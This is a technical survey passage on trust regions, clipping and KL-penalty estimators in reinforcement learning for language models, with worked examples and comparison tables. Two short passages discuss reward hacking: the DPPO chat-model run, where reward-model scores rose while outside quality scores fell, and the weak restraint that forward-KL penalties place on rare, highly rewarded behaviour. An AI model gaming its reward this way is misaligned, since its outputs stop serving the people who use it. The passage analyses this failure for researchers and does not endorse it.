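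Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) reply in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* that the improvement guarantee needs a bound on TV, and that ratios do bound TV if they stay within the clipping range for every action in every state. For a range of 1 − ε to 1 + ε, the paper bounds TV by ε. The true maximum is ε/2, or 0.1 for ε = 0.2, by the formula for TV below.

The same condition also bounds KL, although they contrast TV with KL on this point. The ratios must average 1 under the old policy, so the worst case puts half of that policy's probability on actions with a ratio of 0.8 and half on actions with a ratio of 1.2. KL(old ‖ new) is then only 0.020 nats. Both bounds therefore depend on whether the condition covers all actions or only the sampled ones.

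PPO meets neither condition in practice. Sun and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with a clip range of 0.9 to 1.1 and a learning rate that declined to zero. The ratios ranged from about 0.007 to 4.48 and spread further with each additional pass over the same batch. A range that wide gives no useful bound on TV.

One alternative to clipping is to stop reusing a batch once the average of |r − 1| exceeds a threshold. This method outperformed PPO on many robot-control tasks. The average of |r − 1| estimates twice the average total variation distance (TV), so the method monitors a divergence that the theory uses. But because it averages over states, it can miss a large change in a rare one.

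### Small average KL on the robots

A policy can violate the ratio limit without moving far on average. Engstrom and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with TRPO, standard PPO, and a minimal PPO with only the core algorithm. The largest ratios consistently fell outside the clip range under both versions of PPO. But the mean KL between successive policies stayed below 0.07, the limit they used for TRPO, and the results were similar on states held out from training.

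The two versions of PPO used the same clip, but the mean KL rose over training under minimal PPO, while under standard PPO it peaked about halfway through and then fell. Standard PPO also scaled the rewards, sometimes reduced the learning rate over time, and used several other techniques that the original description barely mentioned or left out. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that how far the policy moves depends heavily on how the software optimizes the objective. In their comparison, these techniques also affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and TRPO did.

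But the maximum KL can be large even when the mean is small. Wang and colleagues measured the largest KL over sampled states under PPO and found that it grew during training. They also found that clipping still restrains the policy. When they widened the clipping range to 0.4–1.6, the largest KL reached 40 nats on some tasks and performance failed on all of them. Removing the clip also led to failure.

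Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, obtained a different result. With a small, tuned learning rate and no clipping, their simplified PPO kept the KL between policies about as low as standard PPO did. The two findings are compatible if small steps can substitute for clipping.

Garg and colleagues offer another explanation for why clipping helps. As the policy moves away from the data, a few samples acquire extreme ratios and dominate the average gradient, and clipping limits their influence. To test this, they removed PPO's three forms of clipping and averaged gradients with a method that resists outliers. This version performed nearly as well as standard PPO on simulated robots. Good performance under clipping is therefore weak evidence that clipping enforces a trust region.

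### A one-sample estimate of total variation

For a language model, the relation between the ratio and TV at one position follows directly from the definition:

TV = ½ · Σ |new(a) − old(a)| = ½ · Σ old(a) · |new(a)/old(a) − 1| = ½ · E[ |r − 1| ],

where the expectation is over tokens from the old policy. (The old policy must give some probability to every token the new one can produce.) In the toy case of a move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), both tokens have |r − 1| = 0.8, and TV is 0.4.

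PPO samples one token and checks whether |r − 1| is at most 0.2. This amounts to estimating TV from a single sample as |r − 1|/2 and checking whether the estimate is at most 0.1. The estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy. For the rare-output policy that moves from (0.001, 0.999) to (0.1, 0.9), the true TV is 0.099. The estimate is 0.0495 for 999 samples in 1,000 and 49.5 for the other.

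The errors follow a pattern, because the clip permits each token to change only in proportion to its old probability. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two tokens:

- One token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, so PPO clips the update, although the token has gained less than 0.01 in probability.
- Another falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, so a clip at 0.8 lets the update through, although TV is at least 0.19.

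In the paper's experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below about 0.15, and they often came from positions where the model's probability was spread over many possible next tokens. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the most frequently clipped tokens included digits, mathematical symbols and words that organize an argument, such as "Wait", "Next" and "Since".

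Removing both the upper and lower clipping limits for tokens with probabilities below 0.1 made the smaller model learn substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the outputs then lost their variety and performance dropped. This supports the claim that PPO's clipping is too strict for improbable tokens, at least on mathematics problems.

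### Measuring the change in probability

The paper's method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), replaces the test on the ratio with a test on a divergence. It blocks a token's update if the divergence at that position exceeds a limit δ and the update would move the ratio further from 1. It always allows updates that move the ratio back towards 1, as PPO does.

Computing the divergence over the full vocabulary at every position would take too much memory, so DPPO uses one of two approximations. The binary version keeps the sampled token and merges all others into a single category, so its TV is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. The top-K version keeps the K most probable tokens under the rollout policy, adds the sampled token if it is missing, and merges the rest. The paper uses K = 20.

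Both approximations are lower bounds on the true divergence. Merging tokens discards information, which can never raise KL. For TV, gains and losses in probability within the merged category cancel. The approximate TV is exact only if the probabilities of all merged tokens change in the same direction, and the approximate KL only if they all change by the same factor.

The binary version therefore doesn't solve the problem that Wang and colleagues identified. In an example like theirs, where A stays at 0.5 while C's probability drops almost to zero, the binary divergence is zero when A is sampled. The top-20 version would detect the change. Its error in TV is at most the average of the two policies' probabilities for the merged category. In one training run, that category held 0.6 percent of the probability at the start and about 0.1 percent after 100 steps.

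These figures are averages, and the approximations can be much worse at a position with many plausible tokens. Suppose a policy gives 1,000 tokens equal probability, then doubles the probability of half of them and reduces the rest to almost zero. The true TV is 0.5, but the binary TV is only 0.001 whichever token the batch contains, and the top-20 TV is at most about 0.02. PPO's ratio test would detect this change, because every ratio is close to 2 or 0.

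The paper compared DPPO with CISPO and with a GRPO variant that raises the upper limit on the ratio. CISPO caps the weight the ratio gives a sample but never blocks a token's gradient. In five sets of experiments with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than the GRPO variant and finished with higher AIME scores. CISPO collapsed completely in one of the 30-billion-parameter runs, and GRPO collapsed in another. The binary and top-20 versions of DPPO performed about equally well, so their different errors seem to have mattered little here.

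In these results, the benefit of the TV version is more likely to come from its leniency towards improbable tokens than from blocking large falls in probable ones. In most of the large runs, the limit on binary TV was 0.2. The GRPO variant blocked any fall greater than 20 percent of a token's old probability, which is never more than 0.2. At these settings, DPPO therefore allowed every fall that GRPO did, including the one from 0.99 to 0.80. For rises, DPPO was stricter only for tokens that started between about 0.74 and 0.80, and then by little more than 0.01.

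A TV limit of 0.15, which the paper used in its smaller stability test, blocks the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. The KL version, whose limit was 0.05 nats, also blocks it, because the binary KL for this fall is 0.18 nats. The KL version allows the rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, for which the binary KL is about 0.0095 nats.

Like PPO, DPPO only removes gradients, so updates for other tokens can still push the policy past the limit. TROLL (2025) replaces the clip with a projection. Where the next-token distribution exceeds a KL limit, TROLL substitutes a nearby distribution that satisfies the limit and computes the gradient through that substitution. It saves memory by using only the most important tokens at each position.

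A better measure of the change from the rollout policy doesn't correct a wrong reward. The DPPO paper also trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model against a learned reward model. Between steps 150 and 450, the reward rose from 51.3 to 70.3, but scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside test of response quality, were lower at the later checkpoints, which the paper identifies as reward hacking. The limit on change from the rollout policy resets with every batch and isn't meant to keep the model near its starting point.

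### Two versions of the old policy

Language-model developers usually generate responses with a program built for speed and compute gradients with a separate training program. Even when both load identical parameters, they can assign different probabilities to the same token, a problem called training-inference mismatch.

Li and colleagues trace the mismatch to several causes. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. The two programs also use different number formats and routines for the same calculation. The resulting differences are tiny for one token but can build up over a long response.

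In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, a rounding difference between the program that generates text and the program that trains the model can lead them to use different subnetworks. The same token can then have a probability of 0.001 in one program and 0.9 in the other. In large systems, the generating program may also use a copy of the model that is several updates old.

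If the rollout probability is 0.001 and the training program computes 0.9, the ratio is 900. (Li and colleagues give the probabilities in the opposite order, which by their own definition makes the ratio about 0.001.) If the response scored below average, PPO leaves this ratio unclipped, as the table of cases shows. It treats the token as a bad action that has become much more likely and applies a very large correction, even though the difference came from the software, not learning.

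Many training programs recompute the old probabilities with the training software and measure the ratio from those, so the clip does not account for the mismatch between rollout and training probabilities. Suppose the rollout policy gave a token a probability of 0.5, the training program computes 0.35 from the same parameters, and an update lowers this to 0.30. The ratio to the recomputed probability is 0.86, which is within the clipping range. The ratio to the rollout probability is 0.6, and the token's probability is 0.2 lower than under the policy that produced the data.

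In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, this mismatch grew as training collapsed in the runs without a trust region, including one that used CISPO's capped weights, and also with MiniRL, a PPO variant that measures its ratios from the recomputed policy. The runs used 1,460 solvable mathematics problems. Each round used eight responses to each of 64 problems, followed by four gradient steps.

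DPPO was the method that stayed stable, but it collapsed when switched to the recomputed policy, with nothing else changed. Using the rollout probabilities directly also removes the need for recomputation, which by the paper's estimate cuts training costs by about 25 percent.

The rule that blocked updates only when a token's probability had fallen by at least 0.5 also failed when the fall was measured from the recomputed policy. It prevented the collapse when the fall was measured from the rollout policy, even though it blocked at most 0.5 percent of updates. The blocked updates therefore probably caused the collapse. However, the test used one small model and a low-precision number format that the researchers chose to make numerical instability easier to see.

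Methods that capped the weights at 3 collapsed earlier than the same methods without the cap. The paper hypothesizes that caps mostly affect improbable tokens, whose ratios vary most, and so bias the gradient against those tokens.

### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues object to blocking individual tokens. Their improvement bound depends on the largest KL between the rollout policy and the current policy. Removing tokens from the gradient changes neither policy, so it cannot restore the guarantee when the two policies are already too far apart. Their method, Trust Region Masking, discards whole responses instead. It computes the KL over the whole vocabulary, since both programs' full outputs are available.

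The objection applies equally to discarding responses, which also leaves the two policies unchanged. Li and colleagues concede this later in the same paper. If the KL is within the limit in every reachable context, no response is discarded and the mask has no effect. If the KL exceeds the limit in any of them, their error bound no longer holds, and the objective computed from the accepted responses can differ greatly from the full surrogate objective. This can happen even when rejections are very rare, because the rejected responses tend to have the largest ratios.

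Besides the evidence that a low rejection rate provides, the mask's only benefit is that it makes the gradient less noisy by removing extreme responses. Token masks also reduce gradient noise.

The paper also derives a guarantee that doesn't require the limit to hold everywhere. This guarantee equals the predicted gain on accepted responses, minus the error on those responses, the share of responses rejected, and the TV between the policies' distributions over whole responses. Li and colleagues recommend an acceptance rate above 70 percent. At 70 percent, rejections alone subtract 0.3 from the guarantee, and the reward can be at most 1.

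Both kinds of mask can still influence later policies by changing the direction of the next update, so experiments are needed to find out which works better. Li and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and found that training was less stable with PPO's clip than with token-level weighting and no clip. Training was stable when they discarded responses whose largest KL was above 0.05, or when they discarded those whose average KL was above 0.001. Looser limits of 0.1 on the largest KL and 0.002 on the average each failed alone, but training was stable when both were applied.

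Discarding every response whose largest per-token KL exceeds a limit removes long responses more often than short ones. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, independently of the others, about 90 percent of 1,000-token responses are kept, but only 20 percent of 16,000-token responses are. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in 2025, also makes one decision per response. It clips the geometric mean of the response's token ratios the way PPO clips a single token's ratio. The logarithm of this mean is the average of the tokens' log-ratios. For responses of equal length, its expected value is minus the sequence-level KL(rollout ‖ policy) divided by the length, so GSPO in effect tests a one-sample estimate of that KL.

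Rises and falls in token probability can cancel in this estimate. If half of the tokens in a response double in probability and the other half drop by half, the geometric mean of the ratios is exactly 1. The clipping range also has to be very narrow for long responses, because a geometric mean of 1.0003 over 4,096 tokens means the whole response has become 3.4 times as likely.

### Limits that vary along a response

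Mao and colleagues build their tighter limits on early tokens and prefixes into a token mask. Their method multiplies each token's TV by a weight that declines along the response. If the weighted TV exceeds δ, the method blocks updates that would move the ratio further from 1. It also reduces the change permitted at the next token once the average TV over the preceding tokens exceeds a second limit.

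In the error bound that motivates the weights, a token's influence declines to zero by the end of the response, but the weights decline only from 1 to 0.8. The last token may therefore change by only 25 percent more than the first. In an ablation, assigning the same set of limits to random positions lowered the scores, so the order seems to matter.

For models without earlier instruction training, the limit on the average varies by response. The software sets it at the 90th percentile of the response's token-level TVs, but keeps it between a fixed minimum and twice that minimum. A response that has drifted further can therefore get a looser limit. Mao and colleagues did this to avoid blocking too many updates early in training, when divergences are large.

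The table compares the methods on three years of AIME problems. It gives the percentage of correct answers at each method's best checkpoint within the same number of training steps.

| Method | Quantity it tests | 1.7B | 8B base | 30B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | One token's ratio | 27.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | None; caps the weight | 28.8 | 29.6 | collapsed |
| DPPO | Top-20 TV at one position | 28.2 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
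| Trust Region Masking, maximum | Largest KL in the response | 25.2 | 26.7 | 20.3 |
| Trust Region Masking, average | Average KL in the response | 26.9 | 28.0 | 49.0 |
| Mao and colleagues' method | Weighted TV and its running average | 31.9 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

The comparison with DPPO is the most informative because both methods used the same approximation to TV and the same basic limit. Spreading the permitted change differently along the response raised the score by 2.2 to 5.6 points in these three settings. All the scores are somewhat optimistic because each method's best checkpoint was chosen on the same problems used for scoring.

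On the 30-billion-parameter model, discarding responses by their largest KL did worst of the methods that didn't collapse. That model wrote the longest responses, up to about 16,000 tokens, so the method's bias against long responses may be part of the reason. CISPO did better than DPPO on the two smaller models in the table but collapsed on the largest, which suggests that small-scale tests are a poor guide to whether a method needs a trust region.

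Mao and colleagues also tried a soft version of their mask, which gradually reduces a token's gradient near the limit instead of removing it all at once. Its scores were in the same range as the hard mask's.

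## The token-level KL penalty in language-model training

Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the rollout policy during each batch. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty to keep the policy near the fixed reference policy. The software estimates this penalty from the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Tang and Munos found that several open-source training programs and the published pseudocode for GRPO estimate the KL correctly but follow the gradient of a different quantity.

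### The intended objective

For a given prompt, the intended objective is

J = E[ R(y) ] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference),

where y is a whole response sampled from the policy, R(y) is its reward, and the KL is the sequence-level reverse KL. Training averages J over the prompts. The policy that maximizes it is

π\*(y) = reference(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this formula for R(y) and substitute the result into J. This gives J = β · log Z − β · KL(policy ‖ π\*). Since Z does not depend on the policy and a KL is never negative, J is largest when the policy equals π\*. In the earlier example, where A earns 1, B earns 0 and β is 0.455, π\* is (0.9, 0.1) and J is 0.733.

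Responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities under π\*. If the reward is always 0 or 1 and β is very small, π\* is therefore close to the reference policy restricted to rewarded responses. Its KL is about log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's success rate. This is 0.69 nats if the reference policy succeeds half the time and 6.9 nats if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. But when β is small, J is only slightly higher for π\* than for other policies that always produce rewarded responses. At β = 0.001, a policy that always repeats the same rewarded response, and whose KL is 20 nats higher, has a J only 0.02 lower.

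### Three estimates from one sample

By the chain rule, the software can estimate the sequence-level KL by adding up estimates for single tokens. John Schulman, the lead author of TRPO, described three such estimates in a blog post. Let w be the sampled token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the policy. Then

- k1 = −log w,
- k2 = ½ · (log w)²,
- k3 = w − 1 − log w.

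For the policy (0.9, 0.1) and the reference (0.5, 0.5), whose KL is 0.368 nats, they take these values:

| Estimate | A sampled (90 percent) | B sampled (10 percent) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

k1 is the log-ratio itself, so its average is the KL by definition. k3 adds w − 1, which averages zero under the policy because the reference probabilities sum to 1. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative. k2 is biased, but the bias is small when the two policies are close.

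The extra term in k3 is meant to reduce noise, and it does so very well for small changes. If the policy is (0.55, 0.45), the true KL is 0.0050, k1 is either 0.095 or −0.105, and k3 is either 0.0044 or 0.0058. For larger changes the advantage can disappear, and in the table k3 varies slightly more than k1. If a policy has cut an output's probability from 0.1 to 0.001, k3 is 0.005 for 999 samples in 1,000 and 94 for the remaining one.

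### Why a correct estimate can have the wrong gradient

Let k(y) stand for any of the three estimates. Its expected value is Σ π(y) · k(y), where π(y) is the policy's probability for output y. Changing the model's parameters changes both factors, so by the product rule

gradient of the expected value = Σ (gradient of π(y)) · k(y) + Σ π(y) · (gradient of k(y)).

The left-hand sum (the sampling term) accounts for the change in how often each output occurs, and the right-hand sum (the formula term) accounts for the change in the estimate for each output. When a program uses k(y) as a loss, automatic differentiation returns only the formula term, because it can't pass through the random draw.

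In the example, the true slope of the KL with respect to A's probability is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. The two terms contribute to it as follows.

- For k1, the formula term is zero, as an earlier calculation showed. The sampling term is 0.588 + 1.609 = 2.20, which is the whole gradient.
- For k3, the formula term is 4.44 and the sampling term is 0.14 − 2.39 = −2.25. They add up to 2.20.
- For k2, the formula term is 2.20, so it happens to equal the gradient of the KL.

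Tang and Munos prove the general results for a single draw from the current policy. With k1 in the loss, the expected gradient is zero, so the penalty adds only noise. With k2, the expected gradient is that of KL(policy ‖ reference), even though k2 is a biased estimate of that KL. With k3, it is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(reference ‖ policy). In the example, the slope of the forward KL is −0.5/0.9 + 0.5/0.1 = 4.44, which matches the formula term.

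The forward KL gradient comes entirely from the noise-reducing term, w − 1. The −log w part of k3 has an average gradient of zero, just as k1 does. The gradient of w is −w times the gradient of log π(y), and weighting the policy's samples by w turns their average into an average over the reference policy. Multiplying w − 1 by any constant c would leave the estimate unbiased but make the pull towards the reference c times as strong. Tang and Munos therefore call the regularizing effect of k3 incidental.

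### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

The estimate can also go in the reward. The software subtracts β · k(y) from the reward as a fixed number, and the policy-gradient method then makes outputs with large penalties less likely. This produces the sampling term. Early work on training from human feedback used k1 in the reward, and GRPO popularized k3 in the loss.

The table gives the slope each choice produces in the example. A positive slope lowers A's probability from 0.9 towards the reference value of 0.5. The correct slope is 2.20.

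| Estimate | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.20 | 0 |
| k2 | −1.12 | 2.20 |
| k3 | −2.25 | 4.44 |

With k3 in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. The policy already produces B too rarely, but a sampled B incurs a penalty of 2.39 and a sampled A only 0.14, so training makes B rarer still. The penalty on a sampled B then grows, reaching 45 when B's probability is 0.01.

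Putting the same estimate in both places restores the correct gradient, which is the sum of the two terms. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gets the same result within the loss by multiplying k3 by π(y) divided by a copy of π(y) that the software treats as a constant. This factor equals 1, so the value of k3 does not change, but the factor's gradient supplies the missing sampling term. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2.

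### What k3 in the loss restrains

Penalizing the forward KL leads to a different optimal policy, which Tang and Munos give as β · reference(y) / (λ − R(y)), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the toy reward and β = 0.455, this policy is (0.82, 0.18) instead of (0.9, 0.1), so k3 in the loss is the stricter penalty here.

For an output that the reference policy rarely produces, the forward-KL objective allows a much larger increase in probability than the intended objective does. Suppose A has a reference probability of 0.001 and still earns a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. With the same β, the intended objective raises A's probability to 0.009, and the forward-KL objective raises it to 0.55. The forward KL averages over the reference policy's outputs, so it mostly measures how much probability the policy has taken away from those outputs and depends little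 on how rare A was under the reference policy.

This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real runs may not. It does show that the same β can mean very different restraint on a rare, highly rewarded behaviour, which is the kind of change that reward hacking involves. (Even a correctly enforced reverse KL may fail to prevent reward hacking, for separate reasons.)

### Tokens and whole responses

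A response has many tokens, and each one influences the contexts in which later tokens appear. Let ℓₜ be the log-ratio k1 for token t, and gₜ the gradient of that token's log-probability. The gradient of the sequence-level KL is

E[ Σ gₜ · (ℓₜ + ℓₜ₊₁ + … + ℓ_T) ],

with the expectation over responses from the policy. A loss that adds up correct token-level gradients gives only

E[ Σ gₜ · ℓₜ ].

The missing terms measure how token t affects the divergence of later tokens. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the policy and reference both give C and D probabilities of 0.5 each for the first. After C, they also agree on the second token. After D, the policy's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1) and the reference's are (0.5, 0.5). The sequence-level KL is 0.5 · 0.368 = 0.184 nats. The policy could reduce it by choosing D less often, and the sequence-level gradient includes a term that favors this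 change. The token-level gradient has no such term because the policy and reference agree on the first token.

With k3, the token-level loss departs further from the intended constraint. Its gradient averages over next tokens under the reference policy, but the contexts come from the policy being trained. Tang and Munos point out that this gradient is not even part of the gradient of any sequence-level divergence between the two policies.

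Putting k1 in the reward gives the full sequence-level gradient if the training method credits each token with all the penalties that follow it. This gradient gets noisier as responses get longer, because the sum of later log-ratios varies more. Zhang and Ba conclude that for long reasoning with reliable rewards, developers should prefer a token-level loss even though it departs from the stated objective.

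Their evidence comes from a 3-billion-parameter model that they trained to answer questions with a search engine. GRPO averaged 31.2 percent over seven question sets. GRPO with a reference policy that slowly follows the trained model, known as an EMA anchor, reached 34.8 percent. WARP, an earlier method that also uses an EMA anchor but penalizes the sequence-level KL, reached 10.6 percent. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the missing terms from the effects of the noise or other differences between WARP and GRPO.

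### Small and large divergences

The wrong gradient matters less when the policies are close, because forward and reverse KL are then nearly equal. For (0.55, 0.45) against (0.5, 0.5), both are 0.0050 nats to four decimal places, and their slopes are 0.202 and 0.201.

Tang and Munos trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, starting from the reference policy. They compared the reward each method reached at a given sequence-level KL. At β = 0.001, putting k3 in the loss and using the correct token-level gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL. At every β, putting k1 in the loss required the most KL to reach the same reward, as expected, because that penalty does not pull the policy toward the reference.

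They then tested a case in which the policies start far apart. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, with no reward, only to reduce its KL from a 70-billion-parameter reference model on its own responses. The correct token-level gradient steadily lowered the sequence-level KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. The sequence-level gradient did better than either, and two standard ways of reducing its noise sped up learning further. One subtracts the average log-ratio of the other responses in the batch. The other drops the log-ratios of tokens before the one being updated, because they contribute only noise.

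This second experiment shows that the choice of gradient can matter a great deal, but distillation is an unusual use of the penalty. A run that starts at the reference policy moves comparably far from it only if training continues long enough. Tang and Munos suggest that long reasoning runs may move that far, but they did not test one.

### Four configurations in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3, testing each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems with four values of β from 0.05 to 1. Every update used responses from the current policy, so older samples did not affect the comparison.

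With k3 in the reward, training collapsed completely or partially at every β on both models. Shah and colleagues attribute this to high bias and variance. The wrong sign in the toy example suggests, more specifically, that the penalty drives the probability of tokens that have become rare towards zero.

With k1 in the loss, training was unstable for most values of β on Llama and for some on Qwen. Where it was stable, the results resembled those of training without a penalty. Both findings are consistent with the penalty's gradient having an expected value of zero and noise that grows with β.

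The other two configurations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were stable. Shah and colleagues tested the resulting models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss on every task. The table gives the average relative gains.

| Model | Mathematics | Science questions |
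|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

The larger gain was outside the training domain for Qwen but inside it for Llama, so the results don't support a general claim that the correct gradient mainly helps generalization.

The comparison also uses the same β for both configurations, which does not make the constraints equally strong. In the toy example, k3 in the loss pulls twice as hard as k1 in the reward at the same β. Shah and colleagues found that raising β lowered scores under both configurations, so a stronger effective penalty could explain part of the gap. The forward KL also stayed lower in their measurements with k3 in the loss, which is consistent with this explanation. Tang and Munos compared methods at equal KL and found little difference between the two gradients, but they measured training reward, not performance on other tasks.

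Another test by Shah and colleagues supports the view that a correct gradient improves performance. They trained Qwen at β = 0.1 with either k1 or k3 in both the reward and the loss, which gives the correct gradient. Both versions outperformed k3 in the loss alone, as did k1 in the reward alone. Penalty strength could still explain some of the difference, because the three correct versions have the same expected pull and k3 in the loss has a different one.

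None of these runs included k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested it on diffusion language models, which fill in many positions at once instead of writing left to right. In its experiments, k3 made training unstable, while k2 gave smooth KL estimates and gradients throughout. The paper applies the estimate to a whole response, where w can be extreme. For example, if a response is 5 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, w is about 148.

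### Samples from an older policy

The results so far assume that the samples come from the current policy. When a program reuses a batch, its samples come from the rollout policy, and even the value of the estimate is wrong. Suppose the rollout policy and the reference are both (0.5, 0.5), and several updates have moved the policy to (0.9, 0.1). The batch contains A and B equally often, so k3 averages 1.27 instead of 0.368. Weighting each sample by its probability ratio, 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, gives the correct value.

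The gradients are also wrong. With k3 in the loss, the slope in this example is 20.2, about nine times the correct 2.20, and with k2 it is 8.4. With k1 it is −4.4, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. k1 in the loss lowers the probability of every sampled token, and these effects cancel only when the samples come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also notes that k2 is biased on old samples, though generally less than k1 and k3. Shah and colleagues found that old samples worsened the instability of k1 in the loss and of k3 in the reward.

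*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identified the missing weight in GRPO's penalty and derived the correct weights for both directions of KL. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* technical report (2025) describes the same correction, which multiplies each token's k3 by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the rollout policy.

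This also changes the direction of the KL, as long as the software differentiates through the ratio. Let r be the ratio and g the gradient of the token's log-probability. The gradient of r · k3 is

r · g · (w − 1 − log w) + r · g · (1 − w) = −r · g · log w.

The terms in w cancel, leaving the gradient of k2 multiplied by r. If the software treats r as a constant, only the second part remains, and the penalty still follows the forward KL. Zhang and Ba also distinguish correcting for old samples from changing the direction of the KL.

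*DeepSeek-V3.2* traces the benefit to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference. If a token has a probability of 0.1 under the reference and 0.001 under the policy, uncorrected k3 pushes its log-probability up with a weight of w − 1 = 99. After the correction, the weight is r log 100 ≈ 4.6r. According to the report, the large weights make updates noisy, and the noise accumulates over training and degrades the model's outputs. The report adds that some domains, including mathematics, do better with a weak penalty or none.

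Like other token ratios, this correction reweights each token but not the context in which the rollout policy wrote it. It still omits the token's effect on later divergence. The published formula also places no limit on r, so a mismatch between the generating and training software could produce very large weights here too.

A penalty can help when samples are old, even without correct weights. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles, using responses that a separate process generated with outdated copies of the model. Training was unstable with no penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although none of these four penalties has the correct sequence-level gradient in this setting.

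### Response length

The GRPO objective divides each response's reward and penalty terms by the number of tokens in that response. Because both terms are divided by the same number, β still sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward within a response. But each token in a 100-token response counts 100 times as much as a token in a 10,000-token response, so the per-token pull towards the reference model is weakest in the longest responses. Shah and colleagues instead divided by the number of tokens in the whole batch, which gives every token the same weight.

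The average is also measured in nats per token, while the intended constraint is in nats per sequence. An average of only 0.001 nats per token adds up to 4.1 nats over 4,096 tokens.

If the penalty is not divided by length, long passages contribute more terms to it than short ones. In *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse models that attempt a problem, then decide whether to stop or try again. An attempt may contribute hundreds of log-ratios, while they treat the decision as a single term. They argue that the penalty therefore constrains how the model writes solutions much more than how it judges them. But the total also depends on the size of each log-ratio, which is close to zero wherever the policy has barely changed and can reach several nats for a single decision.

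### Adjusting the coefficient

Ziegler and colleagues adjust β during training to steer the measured KL towards a target, which can compensate for a penalty gradient that is too strong or too weak. If using k3 in the loss makes the gradient twice as strong as intended, a lower β brings the KL back to the target. Adjusting β can't correct which outputs the penalty restrains, because very different changes to the model can have the same reverse KL.

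With k1 in the loss, adapting β can make matters worse. If the KL stays above the target, β keeps rising, which increases the gradient noise while the penalty's expected gradient remains zero. At the maximum increase of 2 percent per step, β doubles every 35 steps. Adapting β also requires an accurate KL estimate. With unweighted k3 in the example with old samples, β would be adjusted for a KL of 1.27 when the true value is 0.368.

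### Exact sums at each position

Much of the noise in k1 comes from using one token to represent a whole next-token distribution. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) remove this noise with Rao-Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. Here the context is known, so the software can compute the KL over the full vocabulary. In the toy example, it would record 0.368 every time instead of 0.588 or −1.609. Some noise remains because chance still affects which contexts a response reaches.

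Amini and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of the sequence-level KL is unbiased and never has higher variance than the average of k1. They also derive a matching estimate of the gradient. When they trained a model to write text with a chosen sentiment, this gradient made training more stable, and the models more often achieved the best available reward for their KL.

The exact sum requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, often 130,000 to 260,000 numbers per position for current models. Zhang and Ba reduce memory use by computing the sum exactly for the k most probable tokens and estimating the rest from one extra sampled token. With a small correction to its gradient, this estimate is unbiased in both value and gradient for any k, whereas DPPO's top-K divergence is only a lower bound.

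In the search-engine experiments, the top-k version of the forward KL averaged 42.3 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for k3 with the same EMA anchor. Both push the model to reduce the forward KL, so most of this gain probably comes from using more of the distribution at each position. Leaving out the extra sampled token barely changed the result at k = 32.

### The case for the forward KL

Tang and Munos call using k3 in the loss a bug. It is a bug if the developer wants the reverse KL, but a developer may also choose a forward-KL penalty deliberately. Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as one of several design options and require only that the loss have the gradient of the chosen objective. They also fault GRPO, because the missing weight gives its loss the wrong gradient.

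In their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, neither direction of the KL penalty was consistently better. The table gives the percentage of AIME answers that were correct at the end of training for two ways of implementing each penalty.

| Implementation and direction | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable loss, forward KL | 59.4 | 47.0 |
| Differentiable loss, reverse KL | 45.4 | 52.6 |
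| Weighted log-probabilities, forward KL | 59.1 | 48.3 |
| Weighted log-probabilities, reverse KL | 57.1 | 50.7 |

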